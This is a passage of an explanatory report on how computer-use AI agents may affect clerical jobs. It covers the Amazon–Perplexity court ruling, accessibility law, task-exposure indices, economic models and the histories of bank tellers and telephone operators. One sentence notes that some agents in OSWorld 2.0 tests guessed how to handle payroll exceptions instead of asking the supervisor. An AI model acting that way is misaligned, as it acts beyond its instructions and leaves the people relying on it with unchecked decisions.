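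The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that when a user sends the agent to Amazon, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left this ruling in place on 10 September.

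On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and had blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. The August decision concerned a temporary order, not the final outcome of the case. The decision makes suing an agent's developer under these two laws harder, but it does not require any website to let agents in.

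The court's reasoning could still help disabled people, because it treats an agent as something a person uses to visit a site, much like a screen reader. Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent should have the same access rights as the person it represents, and that sites should limit how fast agents work instead of blocking them all. In their proposal, agents would identify themselves to each site and state whom they represent and what task they will perform. Disabled people might reasonably object if this also revealed their disability.

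### What accessibility law requires

Accessibility laws generally require the organisation that provides a website or product to make it accessible. A company can't normally meet that duty by pointing out that its customers could use an agent.

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers many consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, online shops, banking, e-books and transport ticketing. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt, and larger ones can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. Providers can keep using some older products to deliver their services until 28 June 2030.

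In the United States, the rules depend on who runs the website. A 2024 Justice Department rule under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments to make their web content and mobile apps meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle level. The first deadline was 24 April 2026, but that month the department postponed the deadlines by a year, to 26 April 2027 for governments serving at least 50,000 people and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones.

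The ADA also bans discrimination by private businesses that serve the public, but no federal regulation sets a technical standard for their websites, and courts disagree about when the law applies to those sites.

The 2024 rule lets a public body use an alternative method if it provides substantially equivalent or better access. A city might try to justify offering an agent on those grounds, but its case would be weak with a completion rate like the 52.5% in the OLLA study. The city would also have to consider whether residents could check a form before the agent submitted it. A much more reliable agent would strengthen the case.

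Office software often falls outside these rules. The European Act mainly covers consumer products and services, so it may not apply to an accounting program that a firm buys for its own staff. In the US, the ADA requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, unless this would cause undue hardship. An employer might offer a blind bookkeeper an agent instead of replacing an inaccessible program. This could be sensible for that bookkeeper, especially if the developer would take years to fix the program, but the next blind employee would face the same barriers.

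## How much clerical work is exposed to agents?

AI could speed up most clerical tasks, according to studies of its capabilities. Studies of actual use find lower exposure, although data entry ranks near the top in those too. Both kinds of study measure exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, which is not a forecast of job losses. Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers have to decide how to count tasks that AI could do only with software nobody has built yet.

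### Why people still do routine office work

Autor, Levy and Murnane argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003) that computers replace people in mental and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, which economists call routine tasks. They also argued that computers complement people who solve unfamiliar problems or whose work involves complex communication.

Firms still employ payroll clerks, although payroll looks like a job for a computer by this definition. The clerk multiplies hours by an hourly rate and subtracts tax and other deductions, and software has done that arithmetic for decades.

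Part of the explanation is probably that supervisors send in hours in different formats. One sends a spreadsheet, another a photograph of a paper time sheet, and a third an email that reads "same as last week, but Ana was off on Tuesday". A person can enter the hours from all three, but a programmer would have to write separate instructions for each layout, and a robotic process automation script might stop working when a supervisor added a column.

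The programs may also not be connected. If the time clock can't send data to the payroll system, a firm with 40 staff may find it cheaper to have a clerk copy the figures than to pay a developer to link the two. Clerks also handle exceptions, such as an employee who clocked in but never clocked out. Each kind may be too rare to be worth programming, but together they can take up a lot of a clerk's time.

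An agent is best at making up for the missing connection between programs, because it can read the hours in one and type them into another if the firm gives it a login. It can also handle many layout changes, though it may misread a figure, as the best models sometimes did in the office test described earlier. Exceptions are harder, because an agent can apply a written policy on missed clock-outs, but without one it has to ask the supervisor, and some agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests guessed instead.

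Autor and colleagues wrote about computers that needed explicit instructions. An AI model learns much of what it needs from examples, so it can do some tasks that people find routine but programmers had never managed to spell out.

### How researchers calculate exposure

Many studies start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of 923 occupations. The calculation then has four steps:

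1. Take the list of tasks for one occupation.
2. Estimate the share of working time that each task takes up.
3. Score each task from 0 to 1 for how much AI could help.
4. Multiply each score by the task's share of time, and add up the results.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write this as

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

where $\pi_{k,i}$ is the share of time that workers in occupation $k$ spend on task $i$, and $\beta_{k,i}$ is the task's score.

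The usual scale of exposure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues. A task scores 1 if an AI model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It scores 0.5 if the model would need something extra, such as additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 if even that would not be enough.

The table below applies this scale to a payroll clerk. The tasks are a simplified version of O\*NET's, and the time shares and scores are illustrative, not published figures. The chatbot can only exchange text with the clerk, while the agent can also operate the clerk's usual programs.

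| Task | Share of time | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect hours from time sheets and enter them | 30% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Find and resolve discrepancies in time sheets | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calculate pay and deductions, and issue payslips | 15% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Update records when people join, move or leave | 15% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Write reports and answer written questions about pay | 10% | 1 | 1 |
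| Discuss pay problems with employees in person | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | 100% | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The chatbot scores 0.5 on four tasks because it could save enough time only if someone connected it to the firm's systems. The agent scores 1 on three of those tasks because it can use the systems through the screen. The fourth task, resolving discrepancies, stays at 0.5 because doing it quickly might require a separate system to contact supervisors and track their replies.

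Someone else could reasonably score the payslips lower. Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 instructions give full credit for filling in forms through the worker's own login, but treat work with formal approvals and compliance checks as needing extra software. Scoring the payslips at 0.5 would reduce the agent's total to about 0.73.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist

The totals also depend on how much a half score counts. If tasks that need something extra count for nothing, the chatbot's total falls to 0.10 and the agent's to 0.70. If they count in full, both totals are 0.90. Replacing the chatbot with an agent doesn't change the total in that case, because counting those tasks in full means assuming that someone will build the missing software.

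Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. Using their scores, Anthropic puts AI's theoretical reach at 90% in office and administrative work and 94% in computing and mathematics.

The 90% figure probably counts half scores in full. If half scores counted as half, an average of 0.90 would require full scores for at least 80% of office work, but GPT-4, which produced the scores, gave full scores to only 13.5% of tasks across all occupations. The figure is therefore better read as the share of office work that AI might speed up if developers built whatever else was needed.

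Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models score the O\*NET tasks again. They told the models to assume an AI system that could operate browsers and standard office programs, which makes their index more relevant to agents. They then counted the US workers in occupations with a total above 0.5:

| Value of a task that needs something extra | 2023 scores | 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
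| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2026 count of exposed tasks is more than double the 2023 count if tasks that need additional software are excluded, slightly higher if they count as half, and about a third lower if they count in full. Most of the newer models classified more tasks as ones AI could speed up alone, but far fewer as ones that would also need software that didn't exist. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in this second group, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there.

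In a version of the index that the researchers had adjusted to fit observed use of Claude, office and administrative support was among the groups that fell furthest below their 2023 scores. This is surprising because the new instructions list filling in forms, scheduling and editing spreadsheets among AI's capabilities, and these tasks make up much of clerical work. One possible reason is that many clerical tasks received half scores in 2023.

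The method may also have pushed scores down. Each model had to break a task into steps and rate the whole task by the step that took the most time, and its prompt included news articles and facts about the workplace. When Mouchel and colleagues removed both the instructions and the added material, the average score across occupations rose from 0.31 to 0.47. The models were also fairly small, so their ratings may understate what the best agents can do. The fall is therefore weak evidence that clerical work is less exposed than researchers thought in 2023.

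### The International Labour Organization's index

In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published a global index of how exposed jobs are to generative AI. The index drew on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Data entry clerks, payroll clerks and typists had the highest scores. The ILO lowered the scores of many tasks after hearing from people who use the technology, which suggests that ratings made without their input can be too high.

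The index sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), a summary on a European Union website, reports that about 25% of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure and 3.3% have jobs at the highest level. These figures are shares of all workers, including farmers and builders, while the 90% for office work refers to tasks within office jobs, so they don't conflict.

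Exposure figures are easy to misread as job losses. APP's *1 in 4 jobs globally threatened by generative artificial intelligence* calls the exposed jobs "threatened" in its headline, but reports that the ILO considers changes to jobs more likely than mass displacement.

### What people use AI for

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure based on how people use Claude. A task counts only if it scored at least 0.5 in 2023 and appears in at least 100 records of work-related use. It gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. Anthropic then weights the tasks by time, as in the payroll example.

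Data entry keyers were among the most exposed occupations, with 67% of their work covered, compared with 75% for computer programmers. Thirty percent of workers had no coverage.

Suppose only two of the payroll clerk's tasks passed the threshold: entering hours, which people handed over completely, and writing reports, which they did together with Claude. The clerk's coverage would be 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, less than half the agent's total in the table.

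A task can count as covered even if most people still do it by hand, because the threshold of 100 records is about 0.0025% of the traffic in the data. The 67% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude does two thirds of the world's data entry.

The measure can also miss work done with AI other than Claude. For example, authorising prescription refills scored 1 in 2023, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits or the need for special software might explain this, but clinics could also be using another company's product. The measure also excludes any task that scored 0 in 2023, even if people now give it to agents every day. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use in Anthropic's earlier reports.

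*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) bases a different measure on 1.9 million queries to Claude from one week of August 2025. Claude sorted the queries into five patterns, from checking something the user had written to completing a task on its own. Anthropic's data matches each query to an O\*NET task by its content, which links it only loosely to an occupation, since a request to tidy up a list of names could come from a records clerk or a sales manager.

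### What people build agents to do

A person who sends a single query may also just be experimenting. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) looked for stronger evidence of delegation in files that people write to teach an agent a particular job. They compared about 888,000 of these files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with O\*NET's tasks. Most of the 20 occupations with the closest match were in computing, engineering or management, but the list also included production planning clerks and statistical assistants.

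People who publish files on GitHub are not typical office workers. Lee and colleagues also averaged each task's similarity to all 888,000 files, so a clerical task could score low even if one file described it perfectly.

They compared the top half of their index with the occupations that Frey and Osborne, in a well-known study from before modern AI, had rated most at risk from computers. The overlap was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two unrelated lists that each contained half of all occupations would overlap about as much, so the older forecast seems to be almost no guide to where people are building agents.

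*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, examined about 696,000 published tools that agents can call directly instead of working through a screen. It found that only 2.6% could carry out a whole O\*NET task, and 419 of the 923 occupations had no such tools. The count leaves out tools that firms build privately for their own systems, which Cohere thinks may include many for back-office work. Computer-use agents can also work without these tools, so a clerical job with none could still be highly exposed.

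### Which tasks workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over tasks from their own jobs completely. Before answering, the workers considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they worried about losing their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well existing systems could do the tasks. The workers' ratings were collected between January and May 2025, and the study's database, WORKBank, covers 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations.

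Workers' average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Shao and colleagues then divided the tasks into four groups:

| | Experts rate AI as more capable | Experts rate AI as less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation more | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| Workers want automation less | 31.6% | 12.6% |

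Workers' willingness to hand over tasks was only weakly related to experts' ratings of AI's capability, with a correlation of 0.17. For nearly a third of the tasks, AI was fairly capable but workers were less keen to hand them over. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

The survey included data entry keyers, payroll clerks and medical secretaries, but only ten of each. People rating the same task also disagreed a lot, and differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. The four percentages hardly changed when Shao and colleagues kept just the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, so the overall pattern may be sound. But the survey is too small to show whether payroll clerks in general would like to give up time sheets.

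Developers don't seem to follow these wishes. Shao and colleagues matched AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products might serve, and 41.0% of the matches were with tasks in the bottom row of the table. Those tasks make up about 44% of the database, so the share is close to what we would expect if companies ignored what workers wanted. Cohere later compared 65 occupations and found that experts' ratings predicted what developers built, while workers' preferences did not.

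### Why the measures disagree, and what they leave out

A task can score high for capability and low for use, and both scores can be correct, because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues distinguish four layers: what AI can do, what existing products make possible, what people use, and what they have built into their regular work. Payroll could fall short at any of these. An AI model might be able to enter the hours, but the firm might not have a product that lets it. If the firm bought one, the clerk might never open it, or might try it once and go back to typing.

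Even a good measure of exposure may predict hiring poorly. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* that three sets of occupational scores, including the 2023 scores and Anthropic's, had limited power to predict changes in firms' job postings.

The scores also leave out parts of a clerk's job that don't fit into a one-line task description. Someone has to answer for mistakes in the payroll, and the firm may want a person to approve the payments even when an agent has prepared them. The clerk may know that the night-shift supervisor always forgets to record overtime, though nobody has written this down. An employee who was underpaid may want to talk to someone who can fix it.

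Some researchers try to allow for this. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models survey data on how often people in each occupation talk face to face and how important accuracy is. They also told the models to give no credit where the main obstacle was a legally required sign-off in person. In WORKBank, the tasks where workers thought human involvement was essential stood out for how much communication with other people they required. But these descriptions of tasks and occupations are too broad to capture what a clerk knows about a particular supervisor.

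O\*NET also describes jobs as they are now, so it leaves out tasks that agents create. If an agent entered the hours, the payroll clerk would have the new task of checking the entries against the time sheets.

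## Does automating clerical tasks reduce clerical jobs?

Automating clerical tasks usually reduces clerical jobs in the end, though sometimes only after decades. When an agent does part of a clerk's job, each piece of work needs less labour and becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and new kinds of work may appear. For internal paperwork such as payroll, this extra work probably won't make up for the labour saved. The number of jobs is also a poor measure of what happens to the people in them. When American cities automated their telephone exchanges, young women entering the workforce found other jobs, but experienced operators often ended up out of work or in lower-paid occupations.

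### Three effects on employment

Suppose a firm that keeps the books for small businesses starts using agents to enter receipts. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways that this kind of automation affects the demand for labour. The agents replace clerks in entering receipts. The firm's costs fall, so it can lower its prices and win more business, and it may then need more people for the tasks that agents can't do. Over time, the technology may also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as advising clients who previously had no up-to-date accounts.

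Displacement can outweigh the other two effects, even when a technology raises productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the greatest danger to workers comes from "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced human staff even though people generally consider it poor. An agent that cost nearly as much as a clerk would have the same effect, because the clerk would lose the work and prices would hardly fall.

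In the United States, new tasks once raised demand for labour about as much as automation reduced it by displacing workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers, so they may have attributed to automation declines in that share that had other causes.

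New tasks still account for a lot of employment. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. But these jobs often require scarce skills, so a displaced filing clerk may not be able to become a database designer.

### A worked example

The bookkeeping firm can also show how much the outcome depends on customers. Suppose agents take over 40% of its clerks' working time, and assume that:

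- labour makes up 60% of the cost of each set of accounts, and the other costs don't change;
- the agents cost almost nothing and nobody has to check their work;
- the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers;
- wages and quality stay the same, and no new tasks appear.

Each set of accounts now needs only 60% as much labour. Its cost, as a share of the old cost, is $0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.60 = 0.76$, so the price falls by 24%. What happens next depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly customers respond to prices. With a constant elasticity, sales are $0.76^{-\varepsilon}$ times their old level, and employment is

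$$0.60 \times 0.76^{-\varepsilon}$$

times its old level. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by 15% and employment falls by 31%. If it is 2, sales rise by 73% and employment rises by 4%. The break-even elasticity is about 1.86.

Changing the assumptions about the agents gives very different results:

| | Change in price | Employment, elasticity 0.5 | Employment, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
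| Agents take 40% of labour time at almost no cost | −24% | −31% | +4% |
| The same, but fees use up three quarters of the wages saved | −6% | −38% | −32% |
| Agents take 80% of labour time at almost no cost | −48% | −72% | −26% |

The middle row represents a so-so technology, which cuts employment by about a third even when customers are very responsive to prices. The bottom row shows that employment can rise at first and then fall as agents improve. With an elasticity of 2, employment peaks when agents do a third of the work and drops below its starting level once they do more than about 56%. By then, each set of accounts needs too little human work for extra sales to make up for the lost work.

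For internal paperwork, an elasticity below 0.5 seems likely. A company with 500 employees needs 500 payslips a month, however cheap they are. If payroll processing were 1% of the company's costs, a 24% saving on it would reduce total costs by only 0.24%. Even if demand for the company's products had an elasticity of 2, its sales would rise by about 0.5%, and it would still need about 40% fewer payroll clerks. Managers might ask for some extra paperwork, such as a weekly spending report instead of a monthly one, but probably not enough to offset that reduction.

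Demand is more likely to respond when a firm sells clerical services to customers. A shop owner who does the accounts on Sunday evenings might pay a bookkeeper if the price fell by a quarter. Still, an elasticity above 1.86 is a lot to expect. A single bookkeeping firm might see its sales rise by 73% after cutting prices, but much of the increase would come from rivals, who would then need fewer clerks. Total employment depends on the response of the whole market, which would be smaller.

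### The tasks that remain

Tasks that agents can't do limit how far productivity can rise. If clerks still have to do 60% of the original work, each clerk can handle at most $1/0.60 \approx 1.67$ times as many accounts, even if the agents finish their part instantly.

The tasks that AI doesn't take over keep people employed, but possibly on lower pay. The economist Luis Garicano argues that when AI takes over one task, the workers who did it crowd into the remaining tasks, and the added competition for that work lowers its pay (reported in Owens, 2026, *Take the messy job*).

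Pay also depends on which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that anyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that haven't been automated. Automating the simple tasks therefore makes the job harder to enter, so fewer people qualify, employment falls and wages rise. If the expert tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job, which raises employment and lowers wages. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost much of its value when satellite navigation arrived.

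To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its wording was, and then looked at pay and employment in 303 US occupations. The results fitted their predictions. Two clerical occupations that had both relied heavily on routine tasks went in opposite directions:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
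|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over much of accounting clerks' basic record keeping and left them with problems that needed specialist knowledge. Computers also took over stock clerks' tasks such as compiling inventories, and left them with more of the counting, weighing and shelving.

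Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may instead have lost jobs because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1. For internal accounts, limited demand seems at least as plausible as a shortage of qualified people. The higher average pay also doesn't mean that the clerks of 1980 got a raise, because the 2018 average leaves out those who lost their jobs and includes many people who started much later.

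Payroll clerks could follow either path. If agents enter the hours and leave people to sort out discrepancies, the job requires more expertise, as happened in accounting. If agents also learn the tax rules and apply the deductions, the clerk may be left looking over time sheets and approving them, which many more people could do. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that the same activity can be an expert task in one setting and routine in another. Working out deductions may be simple for an accountant but the hardest part of a payroll assistant's job.

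Easier work would not necessarily mean more jobs, either. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations shrank when they lost tasks, whether the level of expertise they required rose or fell. An agent that took over most of a clerk's tasks could therefore reduce both employment and pay.

### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are often cited as an example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. Cash machines do one of a teller's main tasks, yet the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated teller machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. The economist James Bessen attributed the rise partly to new branches, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015) explains. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and each new branch needed some tellers.

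This is the demand effect from the worked example. Banks opened more branches when branches became cheaper, though it is hard to know how many would have opened anyway.

*How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes a rapid decline in the number of bank branches over the past decade, after almost half a century of growth. *Bank teller hiring in 2026*, a blog post by eSkill, a company that sells hiring tests, cites a Federal Reserve study that found 19% fewer branches in 2024 than in 2014. It also gives official figures of 339,200 tellers in 2025 and a projected 294,500 in 2035. If the 2010 count is comparable, the number of teller jobs fell by more than 40% between 2010 and 2025.

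Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that the smartphone caused the decline in teller jobs. Cash machines took over a task inside the branch, whereas banking apps gave customers less reason to visit one. Clerical work could follow a similar course. An agent that copies hours from a time clock into a payroll program takes over one task, but the clerk still has to run the payroll process. If the time clock later sends its data directly to the payroll program, the firm no longer needs a clerk or an agent to copy the hours.

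These figures are job totals and don't show what happens to individual tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that made the projection, expects the number of teller jobs to fall by 13% over the decade. It still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave. Banks would lose only about 4,500 teller jobs a year, so they could make the entire reduction by not replacing everyone who left.

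### Telephone operators

The evidence on telephone operators is much better, because researchers have traced individual women through the census. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, one city at a time, so customers could dial calls themselves.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared towns and cities that had automated their telephone exchanges with others that hadn't yet. It focused on places with up to 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. After the change, the number of young women working as telephone operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

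The national totals don't show this at first, because the telephone network was growing so fast. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Over the same 20 years, the number of switchboard operators in other industries rose from about 6,000 to 41,000.

Young women who entered the workforce after the change were about as likely to have a job as those who entered before it. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. The margin of error on overall employment was slightly larger than the loss of operator jobs, so some of that loss may have reduced overall employment without being detected.

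Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign of new work. They found little evidence that dial telephones created these jobs by making businesses more productive. Young women did worse in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for the workers AT&T no longer needed.

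Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, those over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than similar women in places that had kept manual switchboards. Former operators of all ages who still worked were about ten percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced operators had jobs a year later, but many had been unemployed in between and then earned less.

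### Software in the back office

Robotic process automation is the closest technical precedent for agents, since its scripts also click and type in ordinary office programs. But it is a poor test of the effect on employment, because no record like AT&T's switching dates shows when each office adopted it. If a script takes over a fifth of the work of ten clerks, the firm may leave the next two vacancies unfilled, which looks the same in employment statistics as a quiet year for hiring. It may instead keep all ten clerks and clear a backlog.

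The record of bookkeeping and accounting clerks is more informative, although it reflects the effects of every kind of office software. Their numbers fell by 31% over 38 years. This matches the worked example's result for an elasticity of 0.5, but only by coincidence, since nobody knows what share of their work computers took over. The decline shows that a large clerical occupation can shrink substantially without disappearing, even when software does its core calculations.

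### Are agents different?

Job losses may be larger this time partly because agents can do many kinds of office work. A mechanical switch could connect calls but couldn't type a letter, so women who might have been operators could become typists. An agent can enter data, schedule meetings and prepare invoices, so agents may also be doing the office jobs that a displaced data entry clerk would otherwise move into. New tasks may offer less protection too, because they only help workers if people do them better than machines. A new kind of report won't create many lasting jobs if agents can soon learn to handle it.

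Agents also improve quickly, as their rising test scores since 2024 show. A developer can give thousands of offices a better agent overnight, whereas AT&T had to install machinery in every exchange.

AT&T's experience also provides the main counterargument. Inventors produced a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but the company took nearly a century to fully automate the operators' work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that call switching was tied to almost everything else AT&T did, so the company couldn't change it in isolation.

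Garicano and fellow economists Jin Li and Yanhui Wu apply similar reasoning to AI in their book *Messy Jobs*. As Owens describes it, a "clean" job consists of one repeated task that is easy to check, while a "messy" job combines tasks so closely linked that removing one would harm the rest. For example, a bank manager who researches a small firm's finances needs that knowledge when meeting the client. O'Connor (2026), in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away*, likewise argues that people who predict the rapid automation of white-collar work underestimate what other people's jobs involve.

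Employers may also gain little until they reorganise. Garicano and a colleague studied US police departments that adopted crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments that only installed the computers did not lower their crime rates or solve more crimes. The gains came in departments that also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results.

Something similar may be happening with office AI. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites an experiment with 7,137 workers in 66 organisations, in which active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours a week less on email. The researchers did not detect any broader change in how people divided their time between tasks. Two hours is about 5% of a working week, so 20 such workers save the equivalent of one full-time job. The employer can't cut that job unless someone regroups the work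 of the other 19. (The experiment tested an assistant that people used themselves, so agents that finish whole jobs could have larger effects.)

Checking agents' work also reduces the time saved. If checking took a quarter of the time that agents saved in the worked example, employment would fall by 23% instead of 31% at an elasticity of 0.5. But checking should take less time as agents become more accurate.

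These obstacles protect some clerical jobs much more than others. Data entry is close to a clean job, because the work is repetitive and someone can check the result against the original. An office administrator's job is messier, because it involves arranging meetings, settling disputes over rooms and remembering which clients should not be kept waiting. Agents also require less reorganisation than AT&T's switches did, because they can use the same screens as the clerks.

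A slower decline in clerical employment can let many more current clerks keep their jobs. A 31% fall spread over ten years is about 3.6% a year. Annual openings for tellers equal about 8% of all teller jobs, so if clerks leave at a similar rate, employers could make that reduction just by hiring fewer people. Over two years, the same fall would be about 17% a year, and many clerks would lose their jobs.

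## What has happened to clerical employment so far?

US clerical employment has been falling for decades, and most of the decline came before computer-use agents could do useful work. Since 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI could help with, but researchers disagree about how much of this drop was caused by AI. The main studies don't separate agents from chatbots and other AI tools, so nobody can yet say how many clerical jobs agents have replaced.

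### The long decline

In 2004, about 3.5 million Americans worked as secretaries or administrative assistants, according to the Associated Press' *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce as administrative assistants harness AI* (2026). By 2024 the number had fallen by 40% to 2.1 million, a decline of about 2.5% a year, while the workforce as a whole grew.

AI can't explain much of this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, near the end of the period, and in January 2024 the best agent in *VisualWebArena* still failed more than four fifths of its tasks. The Associated Press points to word processing, speech-to-text transcription and scheduling apps, each of which took over some of a secretary's work.

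Any estimate of agents' effect has to account for this trend. If the number of secretaries fell by another 2.5% next year, the decline would be no faster than before, even if every office had bought an agent.

### Official projections and recent figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts the expected loss of office and administrative support jobs at 752,100 between 2025 and 2035, more than in any other major group. This is a fall of 4.0%, while total US employment grows by 3.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* gives figures for individual occupations:

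| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −5.3% |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | −6.0% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | −6.0% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −5.6% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | −15.9% |
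| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | −25.5% |
| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | −34.4% |

The steepest percentage falls are in small occupations. Data entry would lose about 33,600 jobs, compared with 156,200 for general office clerks. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects data entry to be replaced by a mix of AI, mobile data capture and software that reads text from scanned pages, so agents would not be the only cause of the losses.

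These projections are a poor guide to how agents will affect clerical employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. In its previous round, it projected a fall of 3.9% for the same group, so a year of rapid improvement in agents barely changed the forecast.

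Recent employment figures look somewhat worse than the projections. The office and administrative group had 19.3 million jobs in 2024. The new projection implies about 18.8 million in 2025, because 752,100 is 4.0% of that. This is a drop of nearly 3% in one year, although revisions to the data could account for some of it.

The Bureau also keeps a list of 18 occupations that it considers related to AI, four of them secretarial. According to Gizmodo, employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing along with healthcare, employment in the listed occupations fell by 1.6%.

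The economist Gad Levanon checked whether clerical jobs were shrinking only because their industries were. Fast Company Middle East reports that he used two years of government data to compare each occupation's growth with the average for its industries. Employment of records clerks, bookkeepers and customer service staff was falling rapidly, while employment in management, engineering and law continued to grow. Many lists of jobs at risk from AI had ranked law above data entry and filing.

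Unemployment among office and administrative workers rose only slightly, from 3.6% in June 2025 to 4.0% in June 2026, and was still below the rate for all workers (Fortune, 2026). But the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. About a third of secretaries are 55 or older, so the occupation can shrink through retirement without raising unemployment much.

Australia shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its Department of Employment and Workplace Relations ranked occupations by how far generative AI could automate them, and filing clerks and keyboard operators were among the most exposed. The department's *AI and employment in Australia* (2026) reports that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 5.6% between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth.

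DEWR also compared employment in 355 occupations with each occupation's trend before ChatGPT. An occupation with exposure one standard deviation above the average had about 2% fewer workers by February 2026 than its trend implied. The result was not statistically significant with two other measures of exposure, or when the researchers left the pandemic out of the earlier trend. Routine office work's share of Australian employment had been falling for years before ChatGPT, and has kept falling at about the same rate.

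### Young workers in exposed jobs

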